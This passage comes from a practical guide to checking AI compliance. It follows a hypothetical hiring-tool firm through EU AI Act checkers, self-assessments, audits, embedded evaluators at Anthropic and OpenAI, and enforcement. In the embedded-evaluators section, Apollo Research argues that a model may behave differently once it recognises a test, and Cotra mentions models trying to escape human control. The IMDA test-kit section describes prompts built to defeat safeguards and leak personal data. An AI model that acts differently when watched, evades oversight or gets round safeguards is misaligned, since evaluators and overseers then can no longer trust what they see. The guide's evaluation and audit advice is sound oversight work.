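| Time | Probably under an hour if the user knows the answers | Setup, plus a run that takes longer with more prompts | About 28 minutes to fill in, 2 to run and 7 to review |

### Finding out which rules apply

The European Commission directs questions about the AI Act to its information platform, which has the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* (available only in English), a searchable copy of the Act, a timeline and national contacts. Companies can also ask the Service Desk about their own case.

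The checker works best for people who already understand their system. ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) describes a test in which users had to state whether they were a provider or a deployer, the question the law firm's clients most often need help with. If the Irish supermarket chain sells Shortlist to other shops as TalentFinder but still thinks of itself as a deployer, the checker will list a deployer's duties, even though rebranding has made the chain a provider.

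Compliance checkers are unlikely to catch mistakes in a user's answers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools, including the Commission's, and found none that checked whether answers were complete or consistent. One tool treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places.

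The tools also tend to leave out the requirements for high-risk systems, which take most of the work. Ten of the 12 covered the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the articles on risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, oversight and accuracy. The Commission's checker covered none of these articles. Brackenfold can use it to confirm that Shortlist is high-risk, but not to find out whether its bias test is good enough.

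In six test cases, an average of 83% of the sentences in the Commission checker's reports contained a hedge such as "may". Some caution is right, because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. But a useful report would name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. Brackenfold can do this itself in a short note:

> On 7 December 2026 we used the Commission's checker for Shortlist. We answered "provider" because we sell the tool under our own name. The result was "high-risk" because Shortlist ranks job applicants. Our lawyer checked this against the Act. If a customer rebrands the tool, we will tell them that they may become the provider.

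Brackenfold should also rerun any assessment it saved before the July 2026 amendment, because its start date for hiring tools will be wrong. The European Commission's *Legal notice* warns that information on the site may be out of date and is not legal advice. Only the text in the EU's Official Journal has legal effect.

### Turning an answer into evidence

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) designed AI Management Essentials for small companies that found the existing standards hard to use. The draft questionnaire in *AI Management Essentials* (2024) has 54 multiple-choice questions in ten sections, drawn from the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. DSIT planned to add ratings and recommended actions but decided not to publish the tool.

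The draft is still a good exercise. Suppose Brackenfold's compliance manager fills it in from memory, and a colleague then compares four of the answers with the company's records:

| Question | Answer from memory | What the records show | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What proportion of your AI systems is in your record? | All | Invoices include an AI note-taker that is not on the list | The majority |
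| Can you detect unfair outcomes? | Yes, for all systems | The company tested Shortlist for differences between women and men, but never tested the chatbot | Yes, for some |
| Do you have full records of the data that trained systems you bought? | Yes, for some | The supplier would not say whether its data included CVs | Not for any |
| Do you respond to concerns in a timely manner? | Yes | Staff answered 18 of 24 concerns within 72 hours | No |

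All four answers were wrong, though nobody lied. The manager knew there was a list, a bias test and a complaints address, and assumed they covered everything.

An answer becomes evidence when someone who doubts it can open a dated record and reach the same conclusion. "Yes, we respond promptly" is a bare assertion. A better entry is:

> No. From 1 June to 30 November 2026 we received 24 concerns about our AI systems and answered 18 (75%) within 72 hours. The slowest answer took 19 days. These figures come from the support log, exported on 3 December 2026, and a colleague outside the support team checked them.

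DSIT suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb for "timely", but the form allows only a yes or no answer. A company that answers 75% of concerns on time would tick the same box as one that answers none, so the accompanying note is more informative than the tick.

Another problem with the draft is that a company with no records of its supplier's training data skips the next question, which asks whether it has checked that data for bias. Brackenfold would miss this question because its supplier was secretive, which is when other checks matter most. It should answer anyway and record that it tests every version of the model before use.

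RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, found the draft useful for discovering which policies exist, but suggested adding questions about whether they are appropriate. Brackenfold could truthfully tick "yes" for having a definition of fairness even if its definition were "treating everyone well", which nobody can test.

### Choosing a technique and organising risk work

DSIT's introduction to AI assurance explains the main types of check, such as impact assessments and bias audits. The UK's portfolio gives examples of how organisations have used them, and the OECD's catalogue lists tools from many countries. A company that wants to test a hiring tool for bias can use the portfolio and the catalogue to see what is available.

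The UK portfolio states that including a case study does not mean the government endorses the technique or the organisation behind it. To endorse a tool, officials would have to test it, retest it after every update and decide which uses it suits, since a bias test that works for credit scores may be useless for free-text CVs. Much of the portfolio's information also comes from organisations that want to promote their own tools.

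Before using a tool listed in the OECD catalogue, Brackenfold should ask who tested it, on what kind of system, and how often it was wrong. Being listed doesn't show any of this, so it is a bad reason to give in a technical file for using the tool.

NIST's framework helps a company organise its risk work under four functions. For the bias problem in Shortlist, they could look like this:

| Function | What Brackenfold does |
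|---|---|
| Govern | Names a director who can stop a release |
| Map | Records that career breaks may lower women's scores |
| Measure | Compares selection rates on 900 past applications |
| Manage | Removes employment dates, retests and monitors the remaining gap |

The framework does not set a maximum gap between women and men, so Brackenfold has to choose one and justify it. A company that says it "follows NIST" therefore tells a customer very little about how safe or fair its product is.

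NIST has also been preparing early drafts on documenting datasets and models, for standards bodies to develop further. Brackenfold can borrow headings from them, but following a draft does not show compliance with any law. Brackenfold should check NIST's website before citing any version, especially because the White House called for changes to the framework in July 2025.

### Testing an application

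AI Verify includes questions about a company's processes and tests of its system. According to *moonshot cicd*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a web application checks a company's processes for generative AI against 11 governance principles. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on testing applications built on language models.

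The kit's ready-made tests cover four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and prompts designed to defeat safeguards (AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*). All four matter for Brackenfold's chatbot. If the chatbot can look up applications, for instance, a stranger might get it to reveal someone else's phone number.

If Brackenfold runs 100 prompts on data disclosure and the chatbot reveals nothing, the chatbot might get an A. A small test can miss failures, so the report should give the number of prompts as well as the grade.

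A second language model grades the answers, so someone should also read a sample of them. If that model misses a phone number written out in words, the chatbot's score will be too high.

These tests don't measure selection rates. Version 3.2 of Shortlist could get an A for all four risks despite its gap between women and men, so Brackenfold needs its own bias test as well.

### Language models that check compliance documents

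The main attraction of automated checking is that it saves time and money. In the PASTA study, three lawyers took an average of 8.7 hours each to compare 18 sections of documentation with 18 legal articles, or 324 pairs. A full PASTA evaluation covers about 2,200 pairs across five laws, takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

The filter saves money by skipping pairs that are unlikely to matter, such as a developer's contact details and an article on risk management. It removed 55% of the pairs, reducing them from 4,907 to 2,204. Yang and colleagues give the reduction as 44.9%, but that is the share of pairs that remained.

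PASTA scores each pair from 0 for no violation to 5 for a clear one. Its scores were within one point of the lawyers' median for 94% of the pairs. But most violations in the sample were minor or absent, so a tool that always answered "no violation" could also do well on this measure while missing every serious problem.

PASTA typically erred by giving serious violations lower scores than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but raising too many alarms would be the more cautious error for a compliance tool. A low score from PASTA is therefore not a good reason to skip legal review.

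*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with people trained in law. Each model read 120 excerpts of technical documentation and scored them from 1 to 5 for likely compliance with an article of the AI Act. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on 113 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was much more lenient than the experts, scoring 65 excerpts higher and only two lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made it less accurate overall.

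Newer models may well do better, but they can't remove disagreement about the law. When three experts rated an excerpt about credit scoring, their ratings were 1, 5 and 5. A model that rated it 5 would match the median but would still be wrong if the dissenting expert was right.

Conversational checkers can also give different answers about the same system. Tao and colleagues found that one checker classified a system as banned when the checker ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a user who objects to a correct answer might get a wrong one. Brackenfold should save the whole conversation and the model version, not only the answer it prefers.

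None of these tools can tell whether a document is true. To build their test, Marino and colleagues had a small language model write documentation for systems that did not exist, and the experts' median rating for plausibility was 4 out of 5. A polished file is therefore weak evidence that anyone did the work. If Brackenfold uses a language model to draft its file, it should supply the test results and require a source for every factual statement. Here is a bad draft sentence:

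> Shortlist undergoes rigorous and continuous bias testing.

A better one is:

> We tested version 3.3 on 900 applications on 30 November 2026 (source: signed test report).

Someone then has to open the report and check the number. A model can invent a source as easily as a result.

Automated checks also make it easier to hide a problem. One participant in the PASTA study said that if the tool flagged something, they might remove it from their documentation. Brackenfold should keep the version it submitted, the warning and the reason for each change, so that a reviewer can see whether it fixed the product or only edited the documentation.

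Brackenfold also has to check which laws a tool uses. PASTA used five, including a Canadian bill that never became law and Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. Updating such a tool can be cheap. Processing the EU AI Act for PASTA took just over two minutes and cost $4.44, without human review. Before uploading anything, Brackenfold should remove applicants' personal data and find out whether the operator stores or reuses documents.

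### Whether small firms use the tools

These tools attract plenty of interest, but there is much less evidence that they change what companies do. Tao and colleagues report that one compliance checker, run by a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Some visitors were probably students, lawyers or people who left after one question, and the figure does not show how many worked for small firms.

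DSIT tested a prototype of AI Management Essentials in three pilots with industry and then held a public consultation. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports that most of the 65 responses were positive about the tool. Respondents disagreed on whether it was too much work for small firms, which often lack the time, money and specialist staff. They also struggled with technical terms and with questions about suppliers' training data.

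DSIT now plans simpler guidance, mainly for small firms that deploy AI. The guidance would suit a shop that buys a hiring tool better than it would suit Brackenfold, a small firm that builds one.

The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes a trial that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It found that the acceptable amount of error depends heavily on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. Applications can also fail in more places than the model alone, because developers connect them to other data and software. Since the participants had specialist help, the trial does not show that a small firm could run such tests by itself.

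The PASTA study offers better evidence about what people learn from a tool. Seven of its 12 participants considered themselves familiar with AI rules, but PASTA showed that five of them had overlooked major obligations. Participants were more confident about finding problems than about fixing them. Most of their systems came from research projects and only one came from an industry job, so the results may not apply to companies with customers and deadlines.

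### What a completed self-assessment proves

A completed questionnaire is evidence only of the answers someone gave on a particular day. DSIT stated that completing AI Management Essentials would not amount to compliance or certification, and Tao and colleagues advise against treating a checker's report as evidence of compliance.

When DSIT considered requiring the questionnaire from companies that sell AI to the government, respondents pointed out that someone would need to audit the answers. Otherwise, a careless company that ticked "yes" to everything would look better than a careful one that admitted its gaps. A customer who receives Brackenfold's questionnaire should therefore pick three or four answers and ask for the records that support them.

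A self-assessment is still useful if it leads to changes. It can also show that a company knew about a problem. If Brackenfold records in December 2026 that it answers a quarter of concerns late, and the figure is the same a year later, it can't claim that nobody had noticed. Every "no" needs an owner and a deadline, for example:

> The head of support will bring the share of answers within 72 hours to 95% by 31 March 2027. We will check the log again on 1 April.

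## Getting independent assurance through audits and certificates

Suppose the Irish supermarket chain will renew its contract for Shortlist only if someone outside Brackenfold confirms that the tool selects women and men at similar rates. Brackenfold then has to hire an assessor rather than fill in a questionnaire itself. The value of the result depends largely on what Brackenfold and the assessor agree before the work starts.

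### Agreeing the terms

| Term | Too weak | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Shortlist is fair" | For warehouse jobs, version 3.3 selects women and men at rates less than 5 percentage points apart |
| Criteria | "Industry best practice" | The whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points |
| Access | Documents that Brackenfold supplies | The assessor draws past applications at random, runs the tool itself and lists every request that Brackenfold refused |
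| Independence | "An independent expert" | The assessor owns no shares in Brackenfold, did not help build Shortlist and gets the same fee whatever the result |
| Publication | "Brackenfold may publish the report" | The chain gets the full report, and Brackenfold publishes the result even if Shortlist fails |

The criteria determine how large the test must be, so Brackenfold should set them before asking for a price. Its own retest on 900 applications found a gap of 1.9 points, with an interval of about −4 to 8, so Shortlist would fail. With the same gap, a test on 3,000 applications would give an interval of about −1.5 to 5.3, and Shortlist would still narrowly fail. With 9,000, the interval would be about 0 to 4 and Shortlist would pass.

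If nobody has 9,000 suitable applications, Brackenfold should make a more modest claim. It should not change the criteria after seeing the result.

### Audits, management certificates and conformity assessments

Companies describe three different things as being "certified" or "independently assessed".

| | Audit of a system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
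| Subject | One version of a tool | How an organisation manages its AI work | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management |
| Criteria | Those the parties agree or a law sets | The standard | The AI Act |
| Who does it | Any assessor the parties or the law accept | A certification body | The provider or a notified body |
| Result | A report | A certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks | A declaration of conformity, plus a certificate if a notified body took part |
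| Compulsory | Sometimes, as for hiring tools in New York City | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of checking a system into controls and tests. A control is a process or safeguard, such as a rule on who approves a release. A test measures what the system does. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concerns controls. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance.

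A management certificate is weak evidence of a particular system's accuracy, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy. Suppose two firms measure accuracy before every release and have a director approve the result. One firm's tool picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, and the other's does so 60% of the time. Both firms can hold the certificate. The certificate makes it more likely that the second firm knows its accuracy figure, so a buyer should ask for the figure.

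The buyer should also read the scope on the certificate, which may cover a different product or office. "Shortlist is ISO 42001 certified" is a bad claim because the standard applies to organisations, not products. A better one is:

> Our AI management system, which covers the development of Shortlist, is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not cover Shortlist's accuracy. The accuracy results are in our test report of 30 November 2026.

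An assessor who checks only controls can also miss how people use a system. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight, and all of them are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system. Shortlist could pass all seven even if recruiters open only the first ten names. To test oversight, an assessor could plant 20 obviously wrong scores in a trial run and count how many the recruiters correct.

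### When the EU requires a notified body

A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends on the system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
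| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own legislation requires, often a notified body |

For an in-house assessment, Brackenfold must check that its quality management meets the Act, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. A director then signs the declaration of conformity. The Act does not require the person doing the checks to be independent of the product team, but Brackenfold should choose someone who is.

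A biometrics company has less choice because only the standard on quality management has legal effect so far, so the company can't yet rely on harmonised standards for accuracy, data or oversight. Unless more standards arrive in time, it will need a notified body before December 2027. It should apply early, since Buscemi and colleagues list the gradual appointment of these bodies as one cause of uncertainty about the Act.

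The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the company's tests are not good enough. Its certificate lasts up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

A voluntary audit doesn't replace Brackenfold's own conformity assessment, but the audit report can be part of the evidence.

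### How many records to check

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether Shortlist's log is accurate. She picks 60 records at random, compares each with the original application and finds no fault. If p is the true share of faulty records, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is:

(1 − p)^n

With p at 5% and n at 60, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a log with one faulty record in 20 would pass the check about once in 22 attempts. The highest fault rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the formula equal 0.05. It is close to 3 divided by n, the same shortcut as for testing watermark detectors.

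| Records checked, with no faults | Fault rate could still be about | Faulty records in a log of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1,950 |
| 150 | 2% | 790 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |

If each record takes 15 minutes to check, 300 records take 75 hours and 60 take 15 hours. The size of the log makes almost no difference unless the sample is a large part of it. A clean check of 60 records from a log of 100 would leave room for three faulty ones.

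If the assessor finds one fault in 60 records, the true fault rate could be nearly 8%. To show a rate below 1% despite one fault, she would need to check about 470 records.

The calculation holds only if the assessor chose the records at random and recognises every fault. If Brackenfold chose them, a clean result provides almost no evidence about the other records. If the assessor misses half the faults, the true rate could be twice the figure in the table.

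One group of records can also have many faults even when the overall rate is low. If only 15 of the 300 records came from scanned CVs, up to 18% of scanned-CV records could be faulty. Bias may not be visible in any single record, because each score can look reasonable while women as a group score lower. To detect it, the assessor has to compare selection rates, which is why the audit above needs thousands of applications.

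### Singapore's pilot and the UK's plan

Companies hiring an assessor can also learn from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, the 2025 trial that matched companies with specialist testers. Suitable test data seldom existed, so the testers often had to create it. Testing only the final output was often not enough, and they sometimes needed to examine the steps in between. They used language models to grade answers, but this worked only with careful design and human checks.

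Brackenfold should therefore budget for building a test set and let the assessor see both the final score and what Shortlist extracts from a CV. If the tool reads "2019–2023" as a phone number, an assessor who sees only the scores could spend days looking for the cause. Singapore followed the pilot with a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

The UK wants to improve the assessors. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identified uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles for a market of roughly 500 firms. DSIT planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as a basis for later certifying or registering individual professionals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round planned for spring 2026.

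Starting with people makes sense, because officials can't easily approve a firm's methods until there are settled standards for them. But Brackenfold can't tell from a code of ethics whether an assessor is any good. Until there is a professional register, Brackenfold should ask each candidate for a past report, the names of the people who would do the work, and an example of a system that failed.

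### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of frontier models used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while the company is still using it only in-house, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

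In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outsiders such access. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

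OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to an audit, because it studies the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

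Three of these arrangements show how much the terms can differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results on models used only in-house |

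Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that is a useful model for any audit contract. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. However, OpenAI must approve each evaluator, so it could in principle keep out a persistent critic.

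Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI.

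Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not given them the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. Transluce confirms that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive result would be legitimate, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that there were no problems.

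### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has completed one large assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models.

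They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Benchmark scores alone | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
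| Benchmark scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or method.

Readers can't check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what is slowing the research down. Anthropic said it withheld this information because other developers could use it to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder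 to check.

That reason is plausible, and it fits the company's public argument for slowing AI development. But it would also justify withholding almost any evidence that research has sped up, which was the subject of the assessment. METR's best response was a table listing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement, which they couldn't do if the paragraphs had been removed without notice.

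#### The earlier risk report

The assessment also let METR check what Anthropic had already told the public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the risk report it published in August, but put it below a factor of two. In an unpublished version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

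The published wording was literally consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have imagined something well below two. METR suggested that wording such as "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached this view using the private report and other unpublished data.

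Deeper access can make an assessment more valuable but harder to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written in October under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report. METR's team saw far more for the November assessment, including more that Anthropic wanted to hide from competitors.

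### Assessors chosen by the companies they assess

An assessor who depends on a company for work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. This applies to the firm that audits Shortlist and to notified bodies, since a provider can choose which one to use. It can apply even when the company doesn't pay the assessor. For example, METR needs Anthropic's permission to do its work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

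*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main donors invest in Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

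The comparison with bank supervisors is the weakest part of Anthropic's case, and Gyges is right about it. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. The November findings were also uncomfortable for Anthropic. These examples show that METR will publish criticism, but not whether it left anything out.

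Disclosing conflicts of interest helps, but it leaves the reader to judge how much they matter. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment period and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A ban on job discussions during an assessment and for a year afterwards would be simpler. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods for its assessors.

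METR could also pay for its own use of the models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so this should be affordable.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their assessors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

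The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. A regulator could still copy the design for hiring tools, where an assessor can calculate selection rates. It would be harder to use for frontier models, because few organisations have the skills to assess them and a random draw might pick one that doesn't. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would instead put government staff inside AI companies.

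Even a fully independent assessor needs specific claims to assess and sound methods for assessing them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" frontier companies, because they seldom make structured, falsifiable claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, so she is acknowledging the limits of her own field. The lack of settled methods is also a reason to publish as much evidence as possible, since researchers need that evidence to develop better ones.

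Brackenfold can arrange an independent audit without waiting for a regulator or new science. It can propose three assessors, let the supermarket chain choose one, and pay the whole fee in advance. It can then have a second firm recheck 30 of the 300 log records the chosen assessor examined. If the assessor had wrongly passed a tenth of the 300 records, the recheck would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

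## How compliance is checked and enforced

Brackenfold can refuse an auditor it dislikes, but not a regulator. Its regulator depends on the product and the country.

### Who can inspect what

| Authority | What it supervises | What it can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | AI systems, including Brackenfold's chatbot now and Shortlist from December 2027 | Documentation, data and logs; source code as a last resort | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most duties; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers |
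| The EU's AI Office | General-purpose models | Documents, answers and access to the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's Attorney General | Frontier developers' duties under SB 53 | Documents and testimony, through the state's general subpoena powers | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents, written answers and testimony | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each violation of it |
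| The UK's data protection regulator | Use of personal data, including Brackenfold's own hiring in Leeds | Documents, answers and access to premises | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European Commission imposes the fines in the AI Office's cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems built by the same company as their model. The AI Office is therefore mainly responsible for overseeing OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority oversees Brackenfold's chatbot, which runs on another firm's model.

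Because Brackenfold is outside the EU, it will also need a representative there before it sells Shortlist under the high-risk rules. The representative keeps the technical documentation and receives questions from authorities.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special right to inspect a model. He can compare a developer's published framework with what its staff say under oath, but he first needs a reason to investigate.

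### From a request to a fine

For a high-risk tool such as Shortlist, a national authority would normally go through these steps:

1. **Ask.** The authority sends a reasoned request, and Brackenfold hands over the technical documentation and the logs it controls.
2. **Test.** Inspectors can visit unannounced or sign up as customers under a false name. They can examine the training and test data. They get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough.
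3. **Order a correction.** If the tool breaks the rules, Brackenfold must fix or withdraw it by a deadline of at most 15 working days.
4. **Restrict sales.** If Brackenfold does nothing, the authority can take the tool off its national market and alert the other member states.
5. **Fine.** National law determines the procedure, and in some countries a court imposes the fine. Correcting the fault doesn't rule one out.

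The third step leaves little time. If the order arrives on Monday 10 January 2028, the deadline is Monday 31 January. Brackenfold could hardly assemble 9,000 past applications for a new bias test in three weeks, so it should keep a test set ready.

The AI Office may begin with an informal dialogue with the provider. A formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

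### The fine for a large company and a small one

For most companies the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. Suppose three companies fail to mark AI-generated content:

| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology group | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
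| A retailer with 900 employees | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Brackenfold, with 90 employees | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, a company too big for the small-firm rule can face a maximum fine well above 3% of its turnover, as the retailer does at 7.5%.

The small-firm rule is in Article 99, which covers AI systems, and Article 101, on general-purpose models, has no equivalent. A start-up with 20 employees and €2 million in turnover that trains such a model could therefore be fined up to €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose a fine close to that maximum, but the start-up can't count on its size to protect it.

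Fines alone give Brackenfold a weak reason to comply. A one-in-twenty chance of the maximum fine would cost it €12,000 on average, which is less than the €20,250 it expects to spend on its first technical file. An order to stop selling Shortlist in the EU would cost it far more.

### What signing a code changes

The code for general-purpose models works like the one on marking. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and other companies must justify their own methods. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter in 2025, so it had to justify its own approach to documentation and copyright. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may also receive more requests for information and access.

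The Commission can fine signatories of a code, though it takes their commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

Breaking the code does not automatically breach the Act. If Wrenfield takes 18 days to answer Brackenfold instead of the code's 14, whether it has breached the Act depends on whether Brackenfold got the information the Act entitles it to. A company that advertises that it signed the code and then ignores it could also face a deception claim in the United States.

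### Enforcement in December 2026

#### The EU

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

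*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. It describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency. The second focuses on providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had published no training-data summary.

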